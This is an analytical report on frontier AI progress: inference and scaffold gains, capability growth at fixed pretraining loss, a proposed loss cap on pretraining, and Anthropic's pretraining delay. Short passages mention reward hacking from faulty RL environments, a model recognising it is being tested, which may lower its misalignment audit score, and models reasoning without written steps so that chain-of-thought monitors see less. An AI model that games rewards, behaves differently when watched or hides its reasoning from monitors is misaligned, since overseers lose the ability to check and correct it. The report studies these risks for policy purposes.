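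The AI safety organisation Redwood Research disagrees in *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, which uses METR's data to examine what individual successful attempts cost. For tasks close to a model's time horizon, the cost was about 3% of what a person would charge, and it did not rise from one leading model to the next. Limiting spending to 1/32 of the human cost hardly slowed the trend, and time horizons still doubled about every three months.

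The two results differ mainly because Ord's spending limit has to cover the most expensive tasks that count towards a time horizon, and some of these are much longer than the horizon. GPT-5 needed a limit of over $10 per task to reach a horizon of one to two hours, but its successful attempts at tasks of that length typically cost $1.29. Dividing $10 by 1.5 hours gives about $7 an hour, while the typical successful attempt cost less than $1 an hour.

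Redwood's figure is the better guide to the cost of finished work, although it leaves out failures. If half the attempts fail and failures cost as much as successes, the true cost is about 6% of the human cost, which is still low. AISI's data are consistent with this. The fewest tokens any model needed for a task grew with the human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task ten times as long took between five and ten times as many tokens. Recent models cost more per task mostly because they do longer tasks.

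Ord's curves matter more, however, for a model with fixed weights, because they show the effect of spending more and more on the same model. Every model eventually reaches a point where 10% more spending extends its time horizon by only 1%. At that rate, doubling the time horizon would take about 1,000 times the spending.

If nobody could train new models, the cost of reaching a given level of ability would fall more slowly than it does now. Epoch AI estimates that this cost currently falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. For example, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, at about a third of the total cost. Much of this saving comes from training new models that are smaller or reason more concisely. Without them, further savings would have to come from cheaper chips and more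 efficient software for running existing models.

### What better scaffolds add after release

The most direct way to measure progress without training is to test the same model repeatedly as scaffolds improve. Few people have done this, because evaluators usually move on to a new model. In a follow-up to Davidson and colleagues' study for SaferAI, two researchers writing as Eli and Joel tried to estimate the annual rate of these gains but concluded that the data were insufficient.

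METR (2024) tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, web research and science questions, using scaffolds that METR had developed over about a year. With the simplest scaffold, OpenAI's post-training raised the success rate from 5% for the base model to 30% for the June 2023 version. Better prompts, more tools and a trained rater that chose among eight possible actions at each step raised it only to 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. Two popular scaffolds from other developers did worse than METR's simplest one. The gain from scaffolding is much less impressive than a compute-equivalent gain of 5 to 20, probably because METR used a broad set of tasks and started from a model that already had good post-training.

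METR's 2026 test gave a similar result for newer models. Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into their coding scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, but neither gave a significantly longer time horizon than METR's general-purpose scaffolds. Claude Code and Codex may be more useful when a person checks in, which METR's tasks don't allow. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* also found that most differences in success rate between scaffolds could be due to chance, though the scaffolds differed in cost, speed and how they failed.

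Models can now do some of the work of improving their own scaffolds. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a fixed model groups its failures, proposes small changes to its scaffold and keeps those that pass a test. This requires less human work, but Kim and colleagues' results from 40 candidates suggest that a longer search won't necessarily overcome the model's limits on hard tasks.

Larger token budgets probably offer larger gains than better scaffolds. On AISI's hacking tasks, using 20 times as many tokens made the time horizon seven times as long, or 2.8 doublings. At AISI's estimated pace of one doubling every 4.7 months, that is about 13 months of progress, available immediately to anyone willing to pay for the tokens. Another sevenfold gain would require another 20-fold increase in tokens, if the curve continued that far.

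If the weights stayed frozen and the cost of running a model halved every year, the same money would buy 20 times as many tokens after a little over four years. The time horizon would then double about every 18 months instead of every 4.7 months. Even this rate is probably optimistic for most work, because it is based on hacking tasks, which give unusually clear feedback. When METR raised Claude Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, its time horizon on software tasks barely changed.

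## How far models improved while their base stood still

Spending more on a finished model soon brings smaller gains, but a lab has more room for improvement if it keeps training after its base model has stopped improving. The loss records that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 give some idea of how much. Both include models with almost equal pretraining losses but widely different abilities. If equal loss means an equally good base model, the difference in ability must have come from mid-training, post-training and inference compute.

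### Models with nearly equal loss

In December 2026, Kaplan compared each model's loss with its AECI, the capability score that Anthropic calculates mostly from internal benchmarks. The losses and scores in the table below come from 机器之心. The outlet dates Fable 5.2's release to September, but the table uses November because Anthropic announced the model on 9 November.

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
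|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased Anthropic model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
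| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

The two labs measure loss in different units, so only models from the same lab can be paired. Each yearly rate is the gain divided by the time between the models, calculated from the scores and dates above because Kaplan does not give rates. The pair of the August model and Fable 5.2 has no rate, because the time between an internal model and a public release does not show how long the improvement took.

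| Comparison | Months | AECI gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o3 | 11 | 22.0 | 24 |
| Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | 10.5 | 16 |
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 2 | 4.7 | 28 |

The gain from GPT-4o to o3 is almost as large as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the public ECI. The 2026 rate is much less certain because the interval is so short. If Fable 5.1 came out two weeks earlier or later than the date assumed in the table, its rate could be anywhere from 23 to 38.

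The older gains also appear on Epoch AI's public index, so Anthropic's choice of tests does not explain them. The index gives o1 142.7 and o3 147.1, close to their AECI scores, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on both scales. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for o1 and o3 are each about three points wide and do not overlap. If the AECI is about as uncertain, chance could account for much of the 2026 gains of 4.7 and 3.6 points.

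Models do not always improve this much while their loss stays flat. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 125.7 on the public index, and GPT-4o, released fourteen months later, had an AECI of 127. The two scales roughly agree in this range, so OpenAI's models apparently improved little on these tests between these releases. The steep rise came when OpenAI began using RL on a large scale.

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 form another pair, since Mowshowitz describes their losses as similar. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 with a loss of 0.876 and an AECI of 137. GPT-5.5 came out in 2026, and its AECI is presumably between o3's 149 and the 176.4 of the later GPT-6.2 Astra. That would put it 12 to 39 points above GPT-4.5, a clear improvement, but the range is too wide to give a useful yearly rate.

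### The step to long reasoning

In each of the two older series, most of the gain came from a single step, to the developer's first model trained to reason at length before answering. The step from GPT-4o to o1 accounts for 15.5 of OpenAI's 22 points, and the step from Claude 3.6 to 3.7 Sonnet accounts for 7.6 of Anthropic's 10.5, just over 70% in both cases.

A lab can introduce long reasoning only once, so the rates of 24 and 16 points a year partly depend on the length of the period measured around that change. Claude 3.6 Sonnet improved on 3.5 by 9 points a year before the change, and o3 improved on o1 by 20 points a year after it.

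Epoch AI's trend for the best available models avoids part of this problem because it starts with the first reasoning models, in September 2024, and so leaves out the initial jump. It rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without long reasoning. The 14 points include any gains from better base models at all the leading labs, so a single lab with a fixed base would probably have gained somewhat less.

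### Whether the base models were really equal

Cotra and Denain note that OpenAI measured loss on a fixed set of test text, and that the same network always has the same loss on the same text. The small difference in loss between o3 and GPT-4o therefore suggests that OpenAI changed o3's base at least slightly, perhaps by training it on more recent text. o1's loss matches GPT-4o's to three decimal places, which makes a shared base likely but doesn't prove it, because two different networks could round to the same figure. In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord treats o1, o3 and GPT-5 as the result of heavy RL on an existing pretrained model.

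Equal quality matters more than identical weights when we ask what happens if base models stop improving. But a new base with the same loss can take less compute to run, so we can't tell from the pairs how much of the gain a lab would have made if it had kept exactly the same network.

The small differences in loss matter little for the OpenAI series. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and its AECI was 10 points higher. At that ratio, o3's 0.002 advantage in loss would account for only 0.7 points of its 22-point AECI gain.

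Better base models could matter more for the 2026 pairs. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5, the loss fell by 0.029 and the AECI rose by 29.4. If the lower loss caused the entire rise, which surely overstates pretraining's effect, each 0.001 drop in loss would add about one AECI point. Better base models would then explain 2 of the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and 5.1, and 1 of the 3.6 points between the August model and Fable 5.2. The yearly rate for Fable 5.1 would fall from 28 points to 16.

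The choice of test text could hide a larger improvement. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) describes Anthropic as doing the same. A base model might get better at predicting scientific papers while getting no better at code. Loss on code would then stay flat, and the improvement from pretraining would be wrongly attributed to post-training.

A hidden improvement to the base model could account for some of o3's gain, but probably not most of it. GPT-4.5 had roughly ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4o, according to Karpathy's rule of thumb for OpenAI's version numbers, but scored only 10 points higher. An improvement that barely changed the loss on code is unlikely to have added twice as many points.

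The pairs also don't isolate the effect of RL. A lab may do its mid-training after it measures the loss, and the recorded loss would then not reflect that training, even if it included billions of tokens of worked solutions. The newer models also use more inference compute. o1 and o3 write out long reasoning before they answer and GPT-4o does not, so some of the 22 points come from extra compute used on every question.

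### Which models and tests the record includes

Labs also chose which models to release and which results to publish. A lab has little reason to release a second model on an old base unless it is clearly better than the first. If post-training stops working on one base, the lab can end the series by moving to another. The pairs therefore come disproportionately from periods when training on a fixed base was going well. Kaplan also selected the older pairs to support an argument about regulation, though the public ECI scores show that the gains were real.

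机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested Claude models with its best internal settings but OpenAI's models with the settings available to the public. It is therefore unwise to read much into the difference between 24 points a year at OpenAI and 16 at Anthropic.

A more serious problem is that most of the benchmarks have answers a program can check, and RL works best on such tasks. An index built from them will rise quickly when labs do more RL, even if models improve much less at work without clear answers. For example, longer reasoning barely improved answers to medical questions in the UK AI Security Institute's experiments.

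An index that gave more weight to legal advice or scientific judgement might therefore have put GPT-4o and o3 closer together, though it is unclear how much closer. This bias matters less for forecasts of AI research than for forecasts of the whole economy, because much of AI research consists of programming and experiments with measurable results.

### Whether the gains can repeat

The growth in RL compute behind the OpenAI series would be hard to repeat. RL compute grew tenfold from o1 to o3 as AECI rose 6.5 points. If RL compute now grows only as fast as overall training compute, the next tenfold increase will take about 20 months, and extra RL compute will add only about 4 points a year. This estimate may be too high, because some of the 6.5 points came from better methods and tasks.

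But progress continued after the first jump. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had in the two years before. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts begun in 2024, points out that this was mainly an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's progress on the public index also roughly doubled in speed, but not until late 2025. Each lab had one acceleration, followed by a fairly steady trend.

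nostalgebraist suggests that both accelerations came from large-scale RL, which reached Anthropic later. Others attribute Anthropic's to AI coding agents that help with its research. The available data can't separate the two explanations well. Anthropic had already introduced long reasoning with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, months before its acceleration, so nostalgebraist's explanation requires that the larger increase in RL came some time after the first reasoning model.

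OpenAI's steady trend is better evidence for lasting gains than any single pair of models. OpenAI's models largely set the frontier after the 2024 acceleration, and Mowshowitz sees little improvement in the company's pretraining, apart from GPT-4.5, until GPT-5.3. So OpenAI improved at roughly Epoch AI's 14 points a year for more than a year while its base barely improved. But this was the period when RL compute could grow fastest, and a lab that froze its base today would not have that advantage.

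In the 2026 pairs, Anthropic was still making gains at nearly equal loss, well after RL had stopped being new. Even with the generous allowance for better base models, Fable 5.1 improved on Fable 5 at a rate of 16 points a year. But this gain came within a few months of a new base, when the lab had probably not finished post-training it. A second release could make improvements that the first had missed, and fewer of these would remain for the next year.

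A lab that froze its base model in late 2026 therefore seems more likely to gain 10 to 15 AECI points in the first year than 24. It would probably gain less in later years unless it found much better RL methods or new kinds of tasks. This is a judgement based on a few comparisons, and nobody has yet tried to stay at the frontier for several years with the same base model.

### The proposal to limit loss

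These comparisons became important for policy in November 2026, when Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss to help pace AI development. Labs would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not train past a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone.

机器之心 lists several reasons for choosing loss. It summarises a wide range of abilities in one number and saturates more slowly than benchmarks do. It can also give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for yet. Labs can measure it before RL begins, so they can act on it before a potentially risky stage of training.

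The proposal assumes that a frozen base would slow the growth of finished models enough to matter. This follows from Pachocki's view that other techniques mostly harness the intelligence acquired in pretraining. RL might keep producing gains for a while, but it would have a fixed amount of intelligence to draw on. However, Pachocki does not treat loss as sufficient. Larsen and colleagues list four weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges: loss does not account for advances outside pretraining, it is hard to compare between labs, it is not tied to evaluations a lab can act on, and nobody knows how low it can go.

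### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan accepts loss as a research tool but objects to using it as the main limit. The first objection is based on the equal-loss pairs. Suppose labs had agreed in early 2025 not to train a base model with a loss below 0.89 on OpenAI's scale. The limit would have blocked GPT-4.5, at 0.876, and allowed o3, at 0.902, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Faisal reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

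Anthropic's models show a similar reversal. A loss limit of 0.240, in Anthropic's units, would have blocked the unreleased August model, which had a loss of 0.238 and an AECI of 175.8. It would have allowed Opus 5.5, which had a loss of 0.243 but a higher AECI of 177.4.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned of a version of this problem in new AI laws, which largely assumed progress would come from larger pretraining runs just as companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. Epoch AI makes the related point that a limit on total compute can allow very different models, because different kinds of training turn compute into capability at different rates. A loss limit solves one problem with compute limits, because it also catches improvements in pretraining methods, but it too misses capability gains from RL.

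Kaplan's second objection is that labs could easily manipulate the measure. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a lab could make it look worse with almost no harm to its business. To make a finished model score worse on an index like the ECI, the lab would have to weaken its product or deliberately misreport the results, and auditors would be more likely to notice.

The third objection is that a limit would lead labs to use more RL. As pretraining methods improve, a lab can reach the permitted loss with a smaller network. Each RL attempt then takes less compute, and the lab can run many more attempts with the compute it can no longer use to improve its base. Labs might also move ordinary next-token training into the RL stage, where the limit would not apply to it.

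Kaplan thinks doing more RL on a weaker base could be more dangerous than continued pretraining. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and a scoring flaw in just one can lead to reward hacking. Doing more RL on a weaker base gives such flaws more influence. Kaplan links some recently reported alignment incidents to faulty environments.

As evidence that stronger bases are easier to align, Kaplan gives results from automated audits of four models that entered post-training together. The audits scored misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. Scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, which has the weakest base, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may partly explain its lower score.

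These results support only part of the objection, because they compare stronger and weaker bases after similar post-training. To test the effect of a limit, Anthropic would have to compare a weaker base after heavy RL with a stronger base after less RL, at the same level of ability. According to oaoage, Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary and circumstantial.

Stronger bases also have a safety disadvantage. OpenAI has found that as models' loss falls, they can do more tasks without written reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan acknowledges this and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models could. Kaplan responds that monitor models will improve along with the models they watch. They may, but even a better monitor can't read reasoning that a model never writes down, so it would have to rely more on the model's actions.

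Kaplan's reply assumes that RL on a frozen base would remain productive enough for labs to switch to it. The equal-loss pairs support this assumption for about a year. They support it less for a limit lasting several years, especially since some labs already use as much compute for RL as for pretraining and can no longer expand RL cheaply. If RL gains shrink quickly, a loss limit would work better over time than Kaplan expects.

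Larsen and colleagues agree with Kaplan that RL could greatly improve models without better bases, perhaps enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher, but they still support the limit. They think leaving out RL makes the proposal incomplete, but harmful only if it displaces a better one. Labs could add restrictions on post-training later, and even a temporary slowdown would give safety researchers more time.

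They worry more about what happens when the limit ends. Labs would keep discovering better pretraining methods that they could not use, so a lab that broke the agreement or waited for it to expire could catch up very quickly. Lorica raises the same problem. OpenAI's loss record may already contain a small example. If the backlog explanation of the 2026 acceleration is right, two years of unused improvements reached the company's base models within months. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on pretraining methods, though outsiders would find that restriction much harder to verify than the loss of a finished base.

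### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic has chosen to delay its next pretraining run but has not set a permanent limit on pretraining. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's announcement that the run would start at least six weeks late, moving from November to January. Amodei describes the delay as a precaution rather than a response to an incident, and considers it substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing down but rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

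Amodei's reasoning for a delay this short requires only that the next base is valuable enough for Anthropic to lose something by waiting, and that the extra time improves security and alignment. It does not depend on how much a frozen base could improve over several years. Work on existing bases can continue during the delay, and at 10 to 24 AECI points a year, six weeks of further post-training would add roughly 1 to 3 points. Anthropic also had an unreleased model in November that scored 186.3, 6.9 points more than Fable 5.2. Customers may therefore see better models throughout the delay and notice its effect only when the following generation arrives later than it would have.

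Anthropic may slow its post-training as well. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post notes that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes a trial in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait depends on what the finished model can do, so it would also apply to a model that advanced the frontier through RL on an old base, whereas a limit on loss would miss such a model.

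## How gains from different stages combine

When a lab delays pretraining, it gives up the gain a better base model would have added to its next product. If each stage of training adds a fixed amount of ability, a freeze on base models removes only pretraining's contribution. The lab gives up more if better base models also make RL more productive, and less if RL can teach some of the same things as pretraining. Simply adding the gains fits the data on open models well, but it fails badly when extended to OpenAI's large fall in loss in 2026.

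### Adding points and multiplying compute

The simplest account treats ability as a sum on a scale such as the ECI:

A = A₀ + g(base) + g(post-training) + g(inference)

A₀ is the ability of some starting model, and each g is the number of points that one kind of improvement adds.

Other forecasters prefer to multiply. They express each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain m and combine these into "effective compute", the amount of compute that would give the same result with the old methods:

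E = C × m₁ × m₂ × …

C is the compute a lab actually uses. These two accounts look different, but they can be the same claim in different units. Suppose every tenfold increase in effective compute adds k points of ability:

A = a + k × log₁₀ E = a + k log₁₀ C + k log₁₀ m₁ + k log₁₀ m₂ + …

Because the score depends on the logarithm of effective compute, multiplying that compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points. Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o gives one estimate of k, the number of points added by a tenfold increase. GPT-4.5 scored 10 AECI points higher and, by Karpathy's rule of thumb, had about ten times as much pretraining compute, so k is about 10. At that rate, o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o is equivalent to multiplying effective compute by 10^2.2, or about 160. A model with both improvements would have about 10 × 160 = 1,600 times GPT-4o's effective compute. The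 base-10 logarithm of 1,600 is about 3.2, so the model would score about 32 points higher than GPT-4o, which is the sum of the separate gains of 10 and 22.

The conversion from ECI points to effective compute is much less certain than the points themselves. Before reasoning models, the best ECI score rose by about 6 points a year, while larger runs and better methods together multiplied effective compute by perhaps 11 to 14 a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase in effective compute adds only about 5.5 points, and o3's 22 points would equal a factor of about 10,000 instead of 160. A forecast in effective compute can therefore look far more dramatic than one in index points for the same models.

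The two accounts also disagree when a multiplier depends on scale. The transformer's advantage over older networks grew with the size of the run, so a lab with more compute gained more points from it. And if one technique only raises a model to a level that another has already reached, multiplying their gains overstates the combined result. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues warned against multiplying the factors they had collected.

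### When two stages teach the same thing

The third account subtracts an overlap:

A = A₀ + g₁ + g₂ − o

Suppose mid-training alone adds 6 points, RL alone adds 10, and both together add 12. The overlap o is then 6 + 10 − 12 = 4 points, perhaps because the model learned to check its work in both stages. If o is negative, the stages reinforce each other and the combined gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains.

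When the gains from two stages overlap, it is ambiguous how much each contributed. In this example, RL adds 6 of the 12 points if measured after mid-training, but 10 if measured first. The average over the two orders, which economists call the Shapley value, is 8 points, or two thirds of the total. With synergy, a stage adds more when it comes second. Llama gained little from RL until it had the right mid-training, so removing either stage would eliminate almost all of RL's benefit.

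Ordinary test scores can also create overlap or synergy that isn't there. Take two improvements that each move a model two units along the S-shaped curve used in the ECI, with a slope of 1:

| Test | Neither improvement | One | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| Moderate | 50% | 88% | 98% |

The second improvement seems to add nearly four times as much as the first on the very hard test, but only about a quarter as much on the moderate test. Both improvements raise underlying ability by the same amount, so supporting a claim of synergy requires an ability scale or tests at several levels of difficulty.

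### An additive fit to open models

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested the additive account on 19 reasoning models whose weights are public. Their developers released them between January 2025 and July 2026, and their sizes range from 8 billion to a trillion weights. Ivanov measured how well each base model predicted text written after its training data ended, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted a straight-line formula:

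ECI = a − b × (base model's loss) + c × (release date)

The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so on this estimate about 52% of their progress did not depend on the base model predicting better.

The date term covers every improvement that does not show up in the loss, including RL methods, task collections and longer reasoning. It also covers gains from training on solutions written by stronger models. Open developers often do this, so some of the 6.9 points may have come from better base models at other companies. Ivanov also cautions that the result may not apply to closed models.

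The formula could fit well even if the gains from pretraining and post-training were not independent. Later models usually have both better base models and better post-training, so if a better base made RL more effective, the formula would divide the extra gain between its two terms. With only 19 models, it would be hard to distinguish this from independent gains.

### GPT-4.5 as a test case

OpenAI's older models come close to an experiment on this question. GPT-4.5 had a better base than GPT-4o but no long-reasoning training, while o3 had the training but almost the same loss as GPT-4o. Only one cell is missing:

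| | Without long-reasoning training | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of about 0.90 | GPT-4o: 127 | o3: 149 |
| Loss of 0.876 | GPT-4.5: 137 | Additive prediction: 159 |

The prediction is 127 + 10 + 22 = 159. If each of the three AECI scores is uncertain by about 1.5 points either way and the errors are independent, the prediction is uncertain by about 2.6 points.

GPT-5.5 would be the best model to compare, because Mowshowitz puts its loss close to GPT-4.5's and it had reasoning training, but Anthropic's published comparison does not include a score for it. OpenAI had longer to improve its post-training for GPT-5.5 than for o3, so a score clearly below 159 would be good evidence of overlap, while a higher one could reflect either synergy or newer methods.

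GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, which is 17 points above the prediction, but its loss of 0.761 is also far lower than GPT-4.5's. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. At that rate, the further fall of 0.115 to Astra should have added another 41 points, for a predicted total of 200. Astra is 24 points short of this, despite 19 more months of post-training work since o3. If GPT-4.5's real advantage over GPT-4o was only 7 points, the predicted total is still about 185, which is above Astra's score.

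So either the gains overlap considerably, or a given fall in loss adds fewer points than it used to. GPT-4.5 may be a poor guide to how many points a fall in loss adds, since it was a very large model and may have gained broad knowledge that OpenAI's test on its own code hardly measures. Anthropic also ran OpenAI's models with publicly available settings, as 机器之心 notes, and Astra might score higher with OpenAI's best internal ones. That could account for a few of the 24 points, but hardly all of them.

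### Better bases make RL more productive

Raschka describes pretraining as supplying knowledge and post-training as giving access to it, which implies that improving both raises performance by more than the sum of the separate gains. Suppose a model has learned 60% of the facts on a test and can retrieve half of what it has learned, so it answers 30% of the questions. Learning 80% of the facts would raise its score to 40%, while retrieving three quarters of what it had already learned would raise it to 45%. Both improvements together would raise it to 60%. That gain of 30 points is 5 more than the separate gains added together, because better retrieval also applies to the newly learned facts.

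RL also depends on the base model because it needs occasional successes to reinforce. If a weak base model solves a task on 0.1% of attempts, only 6% of groups of 64 attempts contain a success. With a stronger base that solves it on 2% of attempts, 73% of groups do, so RL gets a usable signal from about twelve times as many groups for the same compute.

Stronger base models did better in RL in the results from Cursor, Llama 4 Scout, and Shen and colleagues' chess models, which fits this mechanism. But none of these results shows how large the effect is at the frontier, where labs don't publish results from applying the same RL to two different bases.

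Trends in finished models are harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight kinds of curve to earlier results on four measures of ability and checks how well each predicts later results. On three of these measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), two straight lines described the results best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

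If reasoning training had added a fixed number of points once, the two lines would be parallel. The steeper line means some part of the gain kept growing. At OpenAI, this growth is very unlikely to have come from better base models, because their loss barely changed before 2026. Growth in RL and inference compute is a more likely explanation, although Epoch AI cautions that heavier RL, more inference compute and written reasoning arrived within a few months of each other, so the trend can't be used to separate their effects.

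The 2026 Claude series is more relevant to synergy, because its bases and its finished models improved together. Anthropic's unreleased models had these results:

| Month | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Across these three models and the four released models from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, each 0.001 drop in loss goes with a rise of about 0.56 AECI points, and a straight line explains about 90% of the variation. This close fit is consistent with Kaplan's view that loss can forecast how strong a model will be. But post-training also improved over those months, so the line counts gains from post-training as gains from lower loss.

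The unreleased models gained 10.5 points in about three months. Earlier models gained 10 to 24 points a year while their loss barely changed. At that rate, post-training would account for roughly 2.5 to 6 of the 10.5 points, leaving 4.5 to 8 for better bases and any synergy between the bases and post-training. To separate the effect of better bases from the synergy, Anthropic would have to apply the November model's post-training to the August base. If most of the gain disappeared, better bases would be making post-training more effective as well as adding gains of their own.

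### Too much pretraining can make later training harder

More pretraining can make a model worse after post-training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. After the same kind of instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They call this "catastrophic overtraining" and attribute it to the weights becoming more sensitive to change during pretraining, so that an update of a given size does more damage to what the model learned in pretraining.

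Springer and colleagues' finding that longer pretraining can hurt later training seems to contradict the chess and mathematics results of Shen and colleagues, in which longer pretraining led to better RL results. The amount of pretraining data may explain the difference. Shen and colleagues trained their billion-weight mathematics model on up to 200 tokens per weight, whereas Springer and colleagues found the harm at around 3,000, or 150 times Chinchilla's ratio. Longer pretraining may help later training up to some point and then start to hurt it.

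Frontier labs could come near that point, since Patel and Han's upper figure for their models was 100 times Chinchilla's ratio. But the OLMo result comes from supervised fine-tuning of a small model. Large-scale RL changes far fewer of the weights, so it might behave differently. A lab that noticed the problem could also stop pretraining earlier or use smaller updates afterwards. Such interference is a reason to choose a base model by its performance after post-training as well as by its loss.

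Later stages can also interfere with each other. For example, a very long fine-tuning stage can reduce the gain from RL. The additive formula omits these effects unless someone measures the overlap directly.

### The missing break in 2026

The loss of OpenAI's models should have provided a clear test of how much improving the base model matters. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate that from February 2026 it fell about seven times as fast as before. The difference in loss between GPT-4.5 and Astra is 0.115, which is large even compared with the difference between OpenAI's early models. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, a difference of 0.08.

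Yet neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index (MCI), METR's combined measure, shows a matching break. Conversely, the 2024 acceleration in ability that nostalgebraist traces to OpenAI came while the company's loss was nearly flat.

Techkoll reports that on 5 December three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested that models differ in how well the base model predicts text and how effectively the finished model uses many output tokens. Improving either raises benchmark scores, because the ECI and MCI let models write as much as is useful. Their explanation for the steady rise in OpenAI's scores is that its models may have improved mainly in their use of tokens at first and mainly in their base models later.

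Suppose, using invented numbers, that ability rises by 14 points a year throughout, with falling loss originally contributing 1 point and better use of tokens contributing 13. When the loss falls seven times as fast, it contributes 7 points, so the contribution from better use of tokens must drop to 7. If falling loss originally contributed 2 points, it now contributes all 14, and token use must have stopped improving. The explanation therefore works only if the slower fall in loss contributed no more than about 2 points a year. At the ratio of ability gain to loss reduction between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, it would have contributed 8 points a year before the break and 56 after it, an increase that would have been obvious.

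Gains from RL were already likely to slow by 2026, because labs could no longer expand RL compute so quickly. A slowdown at about the same time as OpenAI's better base models would therefore be less of a coincidence than it may seem. If the two did coincide, their effects would partly cancel.

Other evidence also suggests that a better base model can do more within a few tokens, while RL teaches it to make good use of thousands. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI reports that letting a model write out its reasoning does not lower its perplexity, so a model can learn to use more tokens without its loss improving. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's ability to reason without written steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

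Progress may therefore look different on tests that restrict how a model works. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It was the only measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration with reasoning models, though Epoch had only a year of earlier results for comparison. If METR's explanation is right, OpenAI's scores on questions that models must answer immediately should show a break in 2026 and little change in 2024. OpenAI could check this by running its old and new models with reasoning turned off.

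### Other explanations for the mismatch

One alternative explanation is that OpenAI used its own code as the test text. If its models improved much faster at code than at everything else, a broad index would show less of the change. In Ivanov's measurements, however, losses on web text, code and other material rose and fell together across the open models, and the choice between them made little difference to the results. This makes an improvement confined to code less likely to be the main explanation, though OpenAI may still have put special emphasis on code in its own training.

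The indices may also be too imprecise to show the break yet. If faster pretraining had raised progress from 14 to 20 points a year, it would have added only 4.5 points by November. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, an ECI of 154.0 with an interval about seven points wide (151.5 to 158.4). New models have results on fewer tests than old ones, so their scores are often uncertain at first. Kinniment and colleagues wrote in the title of their November update that abilities are getting harder to measure.

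The tests may be too easy to measure some of the improvement. Pachocki links a loss of about 0.76 to groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI's models began to solve famous open problems in 2026. An index built from questions with known answers can show little of this progress, because a model that already answers nearly all of them has little room to score higher. Loss did not have this limit, but nobody knows in advance which abilities a given loss will bring. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's curve.

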